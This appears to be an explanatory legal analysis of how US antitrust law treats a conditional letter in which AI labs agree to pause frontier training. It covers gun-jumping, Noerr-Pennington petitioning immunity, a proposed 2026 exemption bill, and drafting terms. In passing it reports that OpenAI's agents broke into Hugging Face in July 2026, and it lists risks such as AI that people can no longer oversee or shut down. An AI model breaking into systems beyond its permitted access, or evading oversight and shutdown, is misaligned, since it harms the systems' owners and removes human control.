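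The waiting-period rules wouldn't apply to the labs' letter, because the labs wouldn't be buying each other. But McCarter & English note that the agencies have also brought gun-jumping cases under the Sherman Act and the FTC's own statute. The closest parallel for the labs is EP's idle drilling rigs. If the labs signed an agreement to reduce output later and then reduced it right away, those would be about the worst facts they could give a court. A change of government wouldn't necessarily help. Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that commissioners from both parties voted for the settlement, and expects enforcers to keep demanding vigorous competition until a deal closes.

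### The interim, step by step

Even before signing, the labs have to settle the terms of a pause without learning too much about each other. They may discuss safety, and they may discuss the law they want because petitioning immunity protects joint lobbying. The risk is in sharing unpublished facts about what each lab will do next in the market, because competitors who know those facts can coordinate without promising anything.

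| Subject | What the labs can reasonably discuss | What each lab should keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| The statute | Draft wording and the case for it | What it plans to build if Congress refuses |
| Safety research | Test methods, published results, warnings about a shared vulnerability | Scores that reveal how close an unreleased model is to launch |
| Verification | How an inspector could tell that a data centre has stopped training | Its own chip orders and training schedule |
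| Terms of the pause | The trigger, the definitions, who decides when work resumes | Release dates, prices, customers |

A shared cap on computing power is hard to fit within this division, because choosing a sensible number requires knowing roughly how much computing power each lab uses, and no lab should tell its rivals. Merging companies deal with a similar problem by setting up a "clean team", a small group, often of outside lawyers, who see both sides' figures and keep them from the people running either business. The oil companies' settlement requires them to use one in future deals with competitors. An outside evaluator could do the same for the labs and publish only a proposed cap. Alternatively, the letter could leave the number blank for Congress or an official to fill in, so the labs would not need to exchange figures.

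After signing, each lab must compete as hard as it would have without the letter. This is hard to show, because a lab that expects a pause in the spring has less reason to begin an expensive training run in the winter. If three signatories put off their winter runs, a plaintiff will say the letter caused it. The labs will say the bill caused it, and an order from Congress would have had the same effect without the letter. They may well be right, but they will have to explain this to a judge afterward, using whatever internal documents survive.

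Hints are dangerous for the same reason. Suppose an executive tells an interviewer, while the bill is in committee, that his company "won't be rushing anything." Without the signed letter about slowing down, the remark would be an opinion, but with it, the remark looks like a report to the other signatories that his company is already slowing down.

None of this should stop a lab from halting dangerous work by itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A signatory that did so would need to record the reason at the time, decide without consulting the other signatories, and resume when its own problem was fixed. But the letter makes an honest solo pause look more suspicious, and a nervous general counsel might advise against one. Signing early could therefore discourage the very behaviour that the letter's supporters want.

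The letter should end if the bill fails. It should also have a long-stop date, like the date in a merger contract after which either side may withdraw from a deal that hasn't closed. Without one, a pause letter could stay on file for ten years, binding nobody, and a plaintiff could still use it as proof of a common plan. When the letter lapses, the clean team should destroy what it collected, and labs that want to try again should sign a new letter. Labs can still be liable for earlier violations after the lapse. Customers generally have four years to sue for damages, and prosecutors have five years to bring charges.

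### A specimen clause

The following text was invented for illustration. A real agreement would need an antitrust lawyer and a long schedule of definitions.

1. Trigger. The duty to pause described in the schedule begins 30 days after the signatories have met the condition in paragraph 3 and Congress has met the condition in paragraph 2. Until then nobody owes that duty.
2. Legality. An Act of Congress is in force that protects the scheduled pause from federal, state and private antitrust claims. An official's promise not to sue does not meet this condition. The signatories may not waive it.
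3. Participation. Every company that the schedule names has signed and has not left.
4. No interim duties. Before the trigger, no signatory has to stop, slow, delay or announce any work.
5. Independent decisions. Before the trigger, each signatory decides alone what to train, release, spend and charge, and gives no other signatory its unpublished plans.
6. Long-stop date. This letter ends on 31 December 2028 if the trigger has not happened by then.
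7. Exit. Before the trigger, any signatory may leave by written notice, without giving a reason or paying a penalty.

Paragraph 2 is the most important. A version conditioned on formal approval would name the official who makes the decision and the statute that authorizes it, and would need to cover the same federal, state and private claims.

Paragraph 7 lets a lab leave without paying a fee, whereas a party that walks away from a merger often has to pay one. A fee in a pause letter would penalize a lab for competing before the law allowed the labs to agree on such a penalty. Free exit weakens the promise, because a lab that pulls ahead during the wait can leave the day before the president signs the bill. The labs could discourage this by lengthening the notice period, but each extra month would bind them a little more before they had permission.

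Paragraphs 4 and 5 state what the law would require anyway. They are useful mainly as instructions to staff, because a court will compare them with what the companies did.

### Three hard cases

Two chief executives might meet at a conference while the bill is in committee. One remarks that it would be a shame if somebody began a huge training run just before the vote. The other replies that his team has plenty of other work. Both companies then postpone their runs. Paragraph 4, which provides that nobody has to slow down, doesn't help them, because the executives have made a second agreement that has no legality condition. The letter strengthens the case against them because it proves that both companies wanted a joint stop and thought a solo one pointless. A third lab that signed the letter and knew nothing of the conversation hasn't joined the second agreement, but it may have to spend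 a lot of money proving that.

Suppose Congress shows no interest, but the president announces that his administration will never sue over a safety pause, and the labs' executives decide that this is enough to go ahead without the condition being met. Paragraph 2 forbids them from waiving the condition, but the parties to a contract can nearly always change it if they all agree, and that includes changing Paragraph 2.

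The legal result then depends heavily on when the labs decided to waive the condition. If they sincerely meant to wait for a statute and changed their minds later, the original letter was probably lawful, and the waiver is a new, unconditional agreement that breaks the law from that day. But if emails show that everybody expected from the start to accept a presidential promise, then the labs' real agreement, made when they signed, was to pause when the White House approved. The First Circuit looked at what the buyer believed would happen, and a court that did the same here would look beyond the text of paragraph 2. Publishing the letter would help a little, because it would be harder to amend quietly. So would requiring each company's board to vote on any change, which would at least leave a record of what the directors were told.

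In the last case, Congress passes an exemption that expires after two years, and the labs pause as agreed. The specimen letter's legality condition decides when the duty to pause begins, but nothing in its seven paragraphs ends that duty when the exemption expires. After that, the labs owe each other an unconditional duty to restrict output, which is what they drafted the letter to avoid.

The agreement can fix this by adding, "The duty to pause lasts only while the protection in paragraph 2 is in force." But then every lab is free to restart on the day the protection ends, perhaps halfway through the safety work that justified the pause, and each has reason to fear that the others will restart first. A lab can stay paused for its own reasons, though it will have to show that they are its own. The labs can't agree to a grace period of a few months, because an agreement to wind down slowly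 is still an agreement to hold back. Congress would have to grant that period in the statute.

An official's approval can fail in a worse way if a court rules, after the labs have paused for a year, that the statute never gave the official power to approve such a pause. Paragraph 2 would then never have been met, and the labs would have spent the year jointly restricting output without protection. The labs can't fix this by drafting the agreement better, so before they rely on an approval they need to know how well it would hold up in court and whether the statute protects companies that relied on it in good faith.

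## Asking the government together for the law or the approval

Congress is unlikely to write an exemption for AI labs unless the labs ask for one, so a conditional pause letter normally comes with a joint request that the government meet the condition. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have already approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Such a request is almost entirely immune from antitrust liability, even though it is an agreement among competitors whose purpose is to restrict competition.

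### The right to ask

The protection began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), usually called *Noerr*. Twenty-four eastern railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks, so they hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would restrict truckers. The firm passed off much of its material as the views of independent citizens. When Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, 41 truck operators and their trade association sued the railroads. The trial judge ruled for the truckers, finding that the railroads' only motive was to destroy a competitor and that they had deceived the authorities.

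The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that when a valid act of government restrains trade, nobody has broken the Sherman Act, because legislatures and executives may decide whether to have such laws. Officials can't decide well unless people are free to tell them what laws they want, and the Constitution protects the right to petition. So competitors may jointly ask for a law that restricts competition. Their motive doesn't matter, since people who hope to profit from a law supply much of the information that governments use. The Court called the railroads' deception "reprehensible" but held that the Sherman Act doesn't punish it.

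In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) the Court applied the rule to requests to executive officials, and lawyers now call it the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. A small coal company had accused the miners' union and the large mine operators of trying to drive small mines out of business, partly by persuading the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal agency. The Court held that this lobbying was lawful even if it was part of a wider scheme that broke the law. The rule did not protect the alleged private wage deal between the union and the large operators. The Court added that a trial judge could let the jury hear about the lobbying if it helped explain the deal's purpose.

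Companies also keep the protection when they work closely with a friendly official. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), the Court refused to make an exception for officials who "conspire" with the companies that lobby them, because officials often agree to do what people ask.

The labs' request for an exemption is legal even if critics are right about the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and the Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the leading labs want to keep smaller rivals out. Suppose the labs persuade Congress to ban training runs above a certain size, and a start-up that had planned one loses its investors. Like the truckers, the start-up has no antitrust claim against the labs that lobbied for the ban.

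The protection also applies no matter who sues. The Court interpreted the Sherman Act as not covering lobbying, so a customer or a state attorney general has no better case under the Act than the Justice Department does.

### "We will stop once Congress permits it"

Suppose five labs write to Congress together: "Please exempt a safety pause from the antitrust laws. We will stop once you do." *Noerr* plainly covers the first sentence. To bring the second under the same protection, the labs would have to argue roughly as follows:

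1. Competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that restrains trade.
2. A restraint that results from valid government action does not break the Sherman Act.
3. The pause would result from government action, because it can't begin until Congress acts.
4. The promise to pause is therefore part of a protected request.

The first two premises are good law. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated them in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), which distinguished restraints that the government imposes from those that private parties impose.

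Whether the third premise holds depends on which law Congress passes. Under a mandate, the government restrains the labs, and their promise hardly matters. Under an exemption, the government only permits the pause, and the labs restrain themselves. The pause would still be lawful, but because of the exemption rather than *Noerr*.

The conclusion is weaker still. In *Noerr* the Court contrasted lobbying with the usual antitrust conspiracy, whose members agree to "jointly give up their trade freedom". Labs that promise to stop also agree to give up some of that freedom, although only later and with permission. Defending the promise therefore requires the conditional intent argument that companies which agree to act only once the law allows it have not agreed to do what the law forbids.

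The labs have a second argument under *Allied Tube*, because a restraint that comes directly from private action can still be immune if it is "incidental" to a valid effort to influence the government. The labs could say that their promise is part of the persuasion, since before spending months on an exemption, members of Congress will want to know whether anyone would use it. This is a reasonable argument as long as no lab has slowed down. But the Court also warned that rivals can't make a price agreement legal by proposing the agreed price to a regulator. By the same logic, the labs may agree on which pause to ask Congress to allow, but asking doesn't legalise an agreement to carry it out.

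A cautious lawyer would therefore split the letter into two documents. In one, the labs would jointly ask for the exemption and describe the pause it should cover. In the other, they would make their conditional promises to each other, with the legality condition as their only defence. If a court found the second document unlawful, the first would still be safe. Alternatively, the labs could drop the second document and each tell Congress separately whether it would use an exemption, but they would then give up the mutual commitment that made the letter worth signing.

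### The lawyers who stopped work

The most important limit for a pause comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a strike by lawyers in Washington, D.C. In the early 1980s the city paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court to defend poor people accused of less serious crimes. About 100 lawyers did most of this work. They lobbied for at least $35 an hour, but the bill to raise the rates failed. In August 1983 the mayor told them that he sympathised but that the city didn't have the money.

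About 100 lawyers then met, and most of them signed a petition saying that "unless we are granted a substantial increase in our hourly rate we will cease" taking new cases. On 6 September about 90% of the regulars stopped. Within ten days, leading figures in the city's courts thought the system was about to collapse. The mayor offered an immediate increase to $35 an hour and promised to support a further increase later. The city council unanimously passed the $35 rate on 20 September, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

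The FTC brought a case against the lawyers' association. An administrative judge wanted to dismiss it, because the higher fees would improve poor clients' defence and the city seemed content. The Supreme Court held the stoppage illegal, even though it was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that poor defendants now had better lawyers, and that the city would not have raised the fees so soon without the stoppage.

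The lawyers argued that *Noerr* protected them because all they wanted was legislation. The justices unanimously rejected this argument. The railroads in *Noerr* had asked the government to impose a restraint, but the lawyers imposed one themselves to put pressure on the government. For two weeks the city couldn't buy the lawyers' services at the old price, and it would have suffered the same loss if the council had passed nothing. The new law ended this restraint rather than creating it. The lawyers remained free to lobby, publicise their cause and explain it to the press.

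Their petition is a little like a conditional pause letter, because in both, a group of competitors ties its own work to a change in the law. But the lawyers would stop working if the government refused, whereas the labs would stop only if it agreed. If Congress ignores the labs, they go on competing and their customers lose nothing.

That difference disappears if the labs pause first. Suppose they all suspend large training runs for a month while a committee considers the bill, to show they are serious. Their customers face a month of weaker competition whether or not the bill passes, and *Noerr* doesn't protect the labs. In *Allied Tube* the Court had already given the example of companies that jointly cut output to "spur legislative action". A letter warning that every lab will stop in March unless Congress acts would be worse, because it repeats the lawyers' petition almost exactly. A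 joint refusal to sell models to federal agencies until the bill passes would also be worse. A single lab may still stop to make a political point, as long as it hasn't agreed with the others to do so.

A court would probably treat the labs like the lawyers, who wanted money, even if the labs' fears about safety are sincere. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected Black residents of Mississippi who boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment, but those residents were customers and had nothing to gain from weaker competition. Labs that pause together save the cost of training and no longer have to fear that a rival will overtake them in the meantime. Calling the pause a symbolic protest wouldn't help much either, because the Court observed in the lawyers' case that every boycott carries a message.

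### Requests that are only a cover

In *Noerr* the Court reserved one exception, for a campaign that is "a mere sham" to hide direct interference with a competitor's business. Under *Allied Tube*, this exception covers people who don't really want the government to act, but not people who do want it to act and use improper means to get that result.

A lab can sincerely ask Congress for an exemption even if it thinks Congress will probably refuse. A court would be suspicious if the labs held monthly meetings supposedly about the exemption for two years without drafting a bill or approaching a sponsor, especially if they compared training schedules at those meetings. A draft bill, visits to committee staff and public testimony would be good evidence that the request was sincere.

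Labs could also misuse official procedures against a company that refuses to join them. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose their rivals' applications for operating rights before agencies and courts. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts, but allowed the rivals to sue over a joint effort to bar them from using those bodies. Signatories of a pause letter would face a similar risk of being sued if they objected to every data centre permit an outside lab requested, whatever the merits.

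Whether the immunity covers lies depends partly on who hears them. The railroads' deceptive publicity was immune, but in *Allied Tube* the Court indicated that false statements to a court, or under oath to a legislative committee, might not be. How far the immunity covers deliberate falsehoods to other official bodies remains disputed. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, urged the Supreme Court to settle this in a case over Merck's mumps vaccine. The uncertainty matters more for a letter that depends on formal approval, because the labs would have to give evidence to an official about how dangerous their models are.

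### Standards that the labs write themselves

Labs that can't wait for Congress may be tempted to write a safety standard, follow it, and offer it to legislators as a model. *Allied Tube* involved a similar private standard, an electrical code that a fire-safety association publishes and many states and cities copy into law. In 1980 a company asked the association to approve its plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 new members to vote against it, spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses, and won by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, before trebling.

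The steel producer argued that it had only been trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code. The Court disagreed, because no government had given the association any authority and people with a financial interest had taken part in its decision. The award covered only the sales the company lost because of the private code itself. The jury had found that the steel producer acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but this belief didn't make it immune.

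Felstead lists standard-setting and a developmental pause as separate kinds of cooperation, but labs that agree on a standard models must meet before release are also agreeing not to release models that fail it. The labs may jointly send such a standard to Congress. If they adopt it before Congress acts, they need independent experts to judge the models, and they need safeguards against bias by the companies with money at stake. These measures would strengthen their case under the rule of reason but would not give them immunity.

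The labs would run a larger risk if they enforced the standard together against outsiders. Felstead names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and all three also sell computing power to other companies. If they jointly refused to supply a lab that had failed the forum's tests, a court would treat them much more severely.

### Petitions and signals

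Chief executives may agree to publish their views on the same day, and even agree on the wording. The railroads in *Noerr* shared a public relations firm, and the decision protects joint campaigns aimed at the public as well as private meetings with officials. But the Court noted that all the railroads' material was about laws and law enforcement, so an executive who also says what his own company will do next is no longer only asking for a law.

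| What an executive writes | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "Congress should exempt a safety pause." | As a petition, even if five executives publish it together |
| "If Congress passes the exemption, my company would use it." | Mostly as a petition, because it helps Congress judge the bill |
| "We will hold back our next model if the others do." | As an offer to rivals |
| "We have nothing large planned this winter." | As information about output, with no request to anyone |

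Amodei's September essay mixed these kinds of statement. Its request for a waiver is a petition, but the essay was also a proposal to his rivals, and the subscribers suing the labs read it that way. There is little guidance on statements that do both. Under *Allied Tube*, judges look at the context and nature of the activity, so testimony to a committee should be more likely to be protected than a quick reply to a competitor on social media.

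Lawful lobbying may still help a plaintiff prove a separate conspiracy. Clinics that serve poor patients have accused four drug companies of conspiring to restrict drug discounts. In August 2025 a federal appeals court in New York revived their case, partly because the companies shared lobbyists and sat on the same trade association's board, which gave them "ample opportunity to conspire". AstraZeneca (2026) and the other companies asked the Supreme Court to decide whether such facts can suggest a conspiracy.

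The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that this inference violates *Noerr* and will frighten companies away from trade associations. The clinics answer that the ruling didn't rest on trade-group lobbying alone, according to Koenig's *Safety-Net Clinics Defend Insulin Suit Revival To Justices* (2026). The question remains open, since Law360's *Justices Want SG's View On 3 Antitrust Cases* reports that in October 2026 the justices asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before them.

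The suit against the AI labs is in California, where the federal appeals court has been more sceptical of such inferences. The brief quotes a 2018 decision in which the court said it had "long been skeptical" of treating trade organization membership as a sign of collusion. This scepticism is of little help to labs that have signed a letter, since the plaintiff already has proof that they agreed on something. The remaining dispute is whether they also secretly agreed to slow down immediately, and joint lobbying gives their staff regular opportunities to make such an agreement. The labs can reduce that suspicion by having people who don't know the training schedule do the joint lobbying.

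## What the changed statute would have to say

Labs that petition Congress together have to ask for a particular law, and a letter that depends on "a change in the law" has to define which change counts. Congress could write the law in four ways. It could exempt the pause from the antitrust laws entirely. It could keep the pause subject to those laws but require courts to judge it under the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss. It could exempt only agreements that an official approves. Or it could order every lab to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

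| Design | Federal enforcers | Suits under state law | Customers' federal suits | Does it reach pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Stopped, within its terms | Stopped only if the text covers state law | Stopped, within its terms | Only if the text names it; some exemptions cover information alone |
| Rule of reason and single damages | Can sue, but can't rely on the per se rule | The same, if the text covers state law | Can sue for the actual loss | Not in the existing statute, which covers joint research |
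| Exemption for approved agreements | Stopped while the approval stands | Stopped only if the text covers state law | Stopped while the approval stands | Yes, if the official may approve a limit on pace |
| Mandate | No case against a lab for obeying | No case against a lab for obeying | No case against a lab for obeying | Yes, directly |

### The cybersecurity exemption

Most proposals for AI legislation follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to warn competitors about hackers because their lawyers had advised caution. The agencies published a statement to reassure them, but according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Act the following year.

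The exemption appears in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It protects private companies that, for cybersecurity purposes, exchange information about cyber threats or help each other prevent or investigate them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could have told every other lab how they got in, and the exemption would probably have covered the exchange. A promise not to train the next model is different, because no lab gives another information or help. The labs could call the pause "assistance" in preventing cyberattacks, but the exemption covers only help in protecting computer systems or the information on them, and courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

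According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the exemption also overrides state laws that would block the sharing it allows, but it doesn't permit price fixing or market allocation.

The law was still in force on 5 December 2026. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed that autumn and again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The renewal signed on 3 February applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another extension runs to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), and a defence bill that the House has passed would renew the law through 2035.

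Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes either adding AI to this law or writing a similar new exemption. This approach suits sharing safety information better than it suits a pause. Just Security concedes that the 2015 law may have changed little about what companies could lawfully do, and that its main benefit was certainty. An exemption for a pause, by contrast, would have to legalise conduct that courts might otherwise condemn per se.

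### Would the 2026 bill cover an agreement to stop training?

Two U.S. senators, one from each party, introduced such an exemption in July 2026. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect the exchange of information about AI security risks, much as the 2015 law does for cyber threats. It would also let companies make agreements to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

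The wording covers a pause because an agreement to stop training limits training. Just Security, whose contributors gave the sponsors input on the bill, mostly discusses milder uses. For example, labs might agree to restrict early access to new models so that Chinese companies can't copy them, or to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release.

Suppose five labs agree not to train any model above a certain size for a year. They would have to meet several conditions to use the exemption.

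The pause must address one of six kinds of risk, including AI that substantially helps to make biological or cyber weapons, AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such problems. A pause after a failed safety test would easily qualify. A general slowdown of the kind Amodei wants, to give safety research time to catch up, would have more difficulty qualifying because the labs have to identify a specific risk. They would probably choose self-improvement. Fears about unemployment or about a few companies gaining too much power wouldn't count.

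Reducing the risk must also be the labs' "exclusive purpose", which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other purpose. A lab that pauses saves the cost of a training run, and a plaintiff will look for emails suggesting that this was a motive. The plaintiff will also say that a lab which stops only if its rivals stop is protecting its market share. The lab can answer that a pause its rivals ignore does little to reduce the risk, which is a good answer if its internal documents support it.

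Good faith and exclusive purpose are an affirmative defence, which the labs have to prove on the balance of probabilities. A customer's lawsuit would therefore usually survive the opening motions, and the labs would have to hand over documents before they could win. The exemption protects honest labs from damages, but not from the cost and embarrassment of a long case.

Finally, before the pause starts, the labs would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need a reply, so they could file on Monday and stop training on Tuesday. The public would have no right to see the notice.

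The attorney general could still ask a court to end the pause. If the attorney general showed that the pause was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall, the labs would lose their protection from an injunction, even if they had proved their good faith. One of those risks is threatening AI development by China. An administration that thinks an American pause would give China the lead could therefore argue that the pause increases the risks, although it would need evidence.

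The bill also leaves two gaps that matter for a pause letter. It protects agreements that limit the training "of artificial intelligence" without requiring that the AI belong to the companies making the agreement, and its rule against boycotts applies only to the information-sharing exemption. Companies that own data centres could therefore argue that the bill allows them to jointly refuse computing power to a lab outside the agreement, since that would limit the lab's training. A judge would probably resist this reading, but Congress could exclude it by adding a few words.

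The other gap concerns state law. The bill borrows the 2015 act's definition of "antitrust laws", which includes state antitrust laws only so far as they are consistent with federal antitrust law (PolicyRisk, *§1501 Definitions*). The 2015 act overrides the remaining state laws, but the 2026 bill has no such clause. A state with a stricter statute could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover violations of that statute. The labs would reply that a state can't punish what Congress has expressly allowed, but in *California v. ARC America* (1989) the Supreme Court let states give customers antitrust claims that federal law denies them.

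### The rule of reason with single damages

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures and limits them to single damages, under federal and similar state antitrust laws. But Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's proprietary information. A pause mainly restricts the labs' other research and development, so the existing act is nearly useless for it.

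Felstead suggests an amendment to allow limits on output if they demonstrably reduce risk. The process would be transparent, open to review and limited in time. Congress could confine the amendment to specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability.

Moving pauses from the per se rule to the rule of reason would not be enough, because *Professional Engineers* would still keep the labs from defending a pause on safety grounds. The amendment would have to explicitly instruct courts to count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit, or clearly state that qualifying limits are lawful.

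Limiting damages to customers' actual losses would help, but the labs would still owe those losses and legal fees, and a judge could still order them to resume competing. A lab that promised to pause once this amendment passed would be promising something a court might later find illegal.

### An exemption that depends on approval

Under this design the labs submit their agreement to an official, who protects it only after finding that it meets a test in the statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act works broadly this way for national defence.

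With government approval, the labs would know before they paused whether they were protected. Under the 2026 bill, they would learn whether their purpose qualified only when a court ruled on it, perhaps years later. A customer who sued over an approved pause would have to challenge the official's decision, and the court would ask whether the official had acted lawfully, without holding a trial on the executives' motives.

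Requiring an official's approval would delay the agreement and give the official a good deal of power over the labs. An official who dislikes one company could insist on terms that hurt it. Congress could reduce the delay by letting an agreement take effect 30 days after filing unless the official objected, as in merger review. It could also limit the grounds for refusal. But the more automatic the approval becomes, the less a court will regard it as a decision by the government, and the more the statute will resemble the 2026 bill.

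### Orders to slow down

Amodei now wants Congress to set some of the limits directly. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

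The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab with a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A lab that finished such a model on 1 March could test it immediately, but couldn't use it to work on a successor until between 30 April and 30 May. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

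Under the pacing principle, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes this as mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The principle sets no dates, so a lab that met the thresholds early could move ahead, much as it could under the checkpoints in Amodei's September essay.

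These limits may delay AI less than supporters of a pause hope. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain, but they are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland, who works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause as soon as possible, would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research.

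The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government a more general power over pace. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

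In the draft language that Hashim and colleagues quote, the companies specify the bounds. If each lab proposed its own figure to the center, the labs would have an obvious reason to compare figures first, so that none proposed a stricter limit than its rivals. They could jointly ask the center for a particular limit, since that is petitioning. But if they agreed privately on what each would propose and follow, that would again be an agreement on output, and an order approving their figures might not cover it. The draft would be safer if the center chose the bounds itself.

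Obeying a mandate protects a lab only up to what the law requires. If the law imposes a wait of 60 days and the labs agree on 120, the other 60 are a private agreement. Amodei also wants the federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and ordinary negligence law to remain. In the passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he writes that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. He is discussing suits over harm that AI causes, so his position doesn't weaken the antitrust protection for a lab that slows down under orders.

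Several other bills would give the government power to stop a single company or model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge, who could halt a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

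A lab that receives such an order is in much the same position as a lab that pauses alone, because its rivals can carry on. A mandate makes a pause letter unnecessary only if it binds all the important labs at once. If Congress passes a law that can stop one company, the letter's signatories still need an exemption for the joint pause.

### Letters signed before the law changes

The labs would sign a conditional letter before Congress passes the statute it depends on. Section 1 covers the making of the agreement, so they need to know whether a later exemption protects the earlier signature. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The 2026 bill has no clause about agreements that companies make before it becomes law.

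Congress did provide otherwise in a dispute over young doctors' jobs. American medical graduates apply for hospital training posts through a national matching programme. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and a computer uses the rankings to assign graduates to posts. Both sides agree in advance to accept the result. In 2002 three doctors brought a class action, *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges*, alleging that the programme and related practices kept residents' pay down by preventing them from bargaining. In February 2004 the judge allowed much of the case to proceed.

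Two months later President George W. Bush signed the Pension Funding Equity Act of 2004. One section provided that running or taking part in a matching programme, or agreeing to do so, does not break the antitrust laws. It also barred plaintiffs from using the match as evidence of an antitrust violation in federal court. The section applied to earlier conduct and to pending cases, but it did not legalise agreements among hospitals to fix pay. The judge dismissed the suit that August after rejecting the doctors' constitutional objections, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2006.

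Congress can protect an agreement retroactively, even during a lawsuit, but it must act before the judgment is final. The Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress may not order courts to reopen final judgments.

The labs could ask for much less than the hospitals received. One sentence could extend the exemption to agreements that companies signed before it became law, provided those agreements had restricted nothing until then. This would protect a conditional letter without excusing labs that had already slowed down together. Copying the 2004 clause instead might also end the subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026, so the labs would be asking Congress to rescue them from a pending case.

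If Congress leaves out such a sentence, the labs can sign again after the exemption becomes law. The statute would cover the new agreement, and the labs would need the argument about conditional promises only for the old one. But each lab could refuse to sign again, which the letter was meant to prevent.

### A drafting checklist

1. The enactment. The letter should either name a bill or describe the protection required, and it should attach examples of laws that don't qualify, such as a renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity act. If it requires protection from all federal, state and private antitrust claims, the 2026 bill would arguably fail, because of the gap in state law and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. Labs that would accept the bill anyway should say so before they sign.

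2. The certifier. Federal courts don't give advisory opinions, so the labs can't simply ask a judge whether the condition has been met. If a majority of signatories decides, one lab may have to stop against its own lawyers' advice. If each lab decides for itself, any of them can escape by finding a lawyer with doubts. An independent antitrust lawyer, whom all the labs choose at signing, is a reasonable compromise, with a right for each lab to leave within a short period after the opinion. No court has to follow that opinion. Under an approval statute, the official's signed decision largely settles the matter.

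3. Scope. The pause in the letter must be no wider than the exemption. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, for example, would have labs hold back related research, but the 2026 bill doesn't mention publication in its list of things that companies may jointly limit. The labs would have to drop that term or ask Congress to add it. The statute should also confine each company to limits on its own models.

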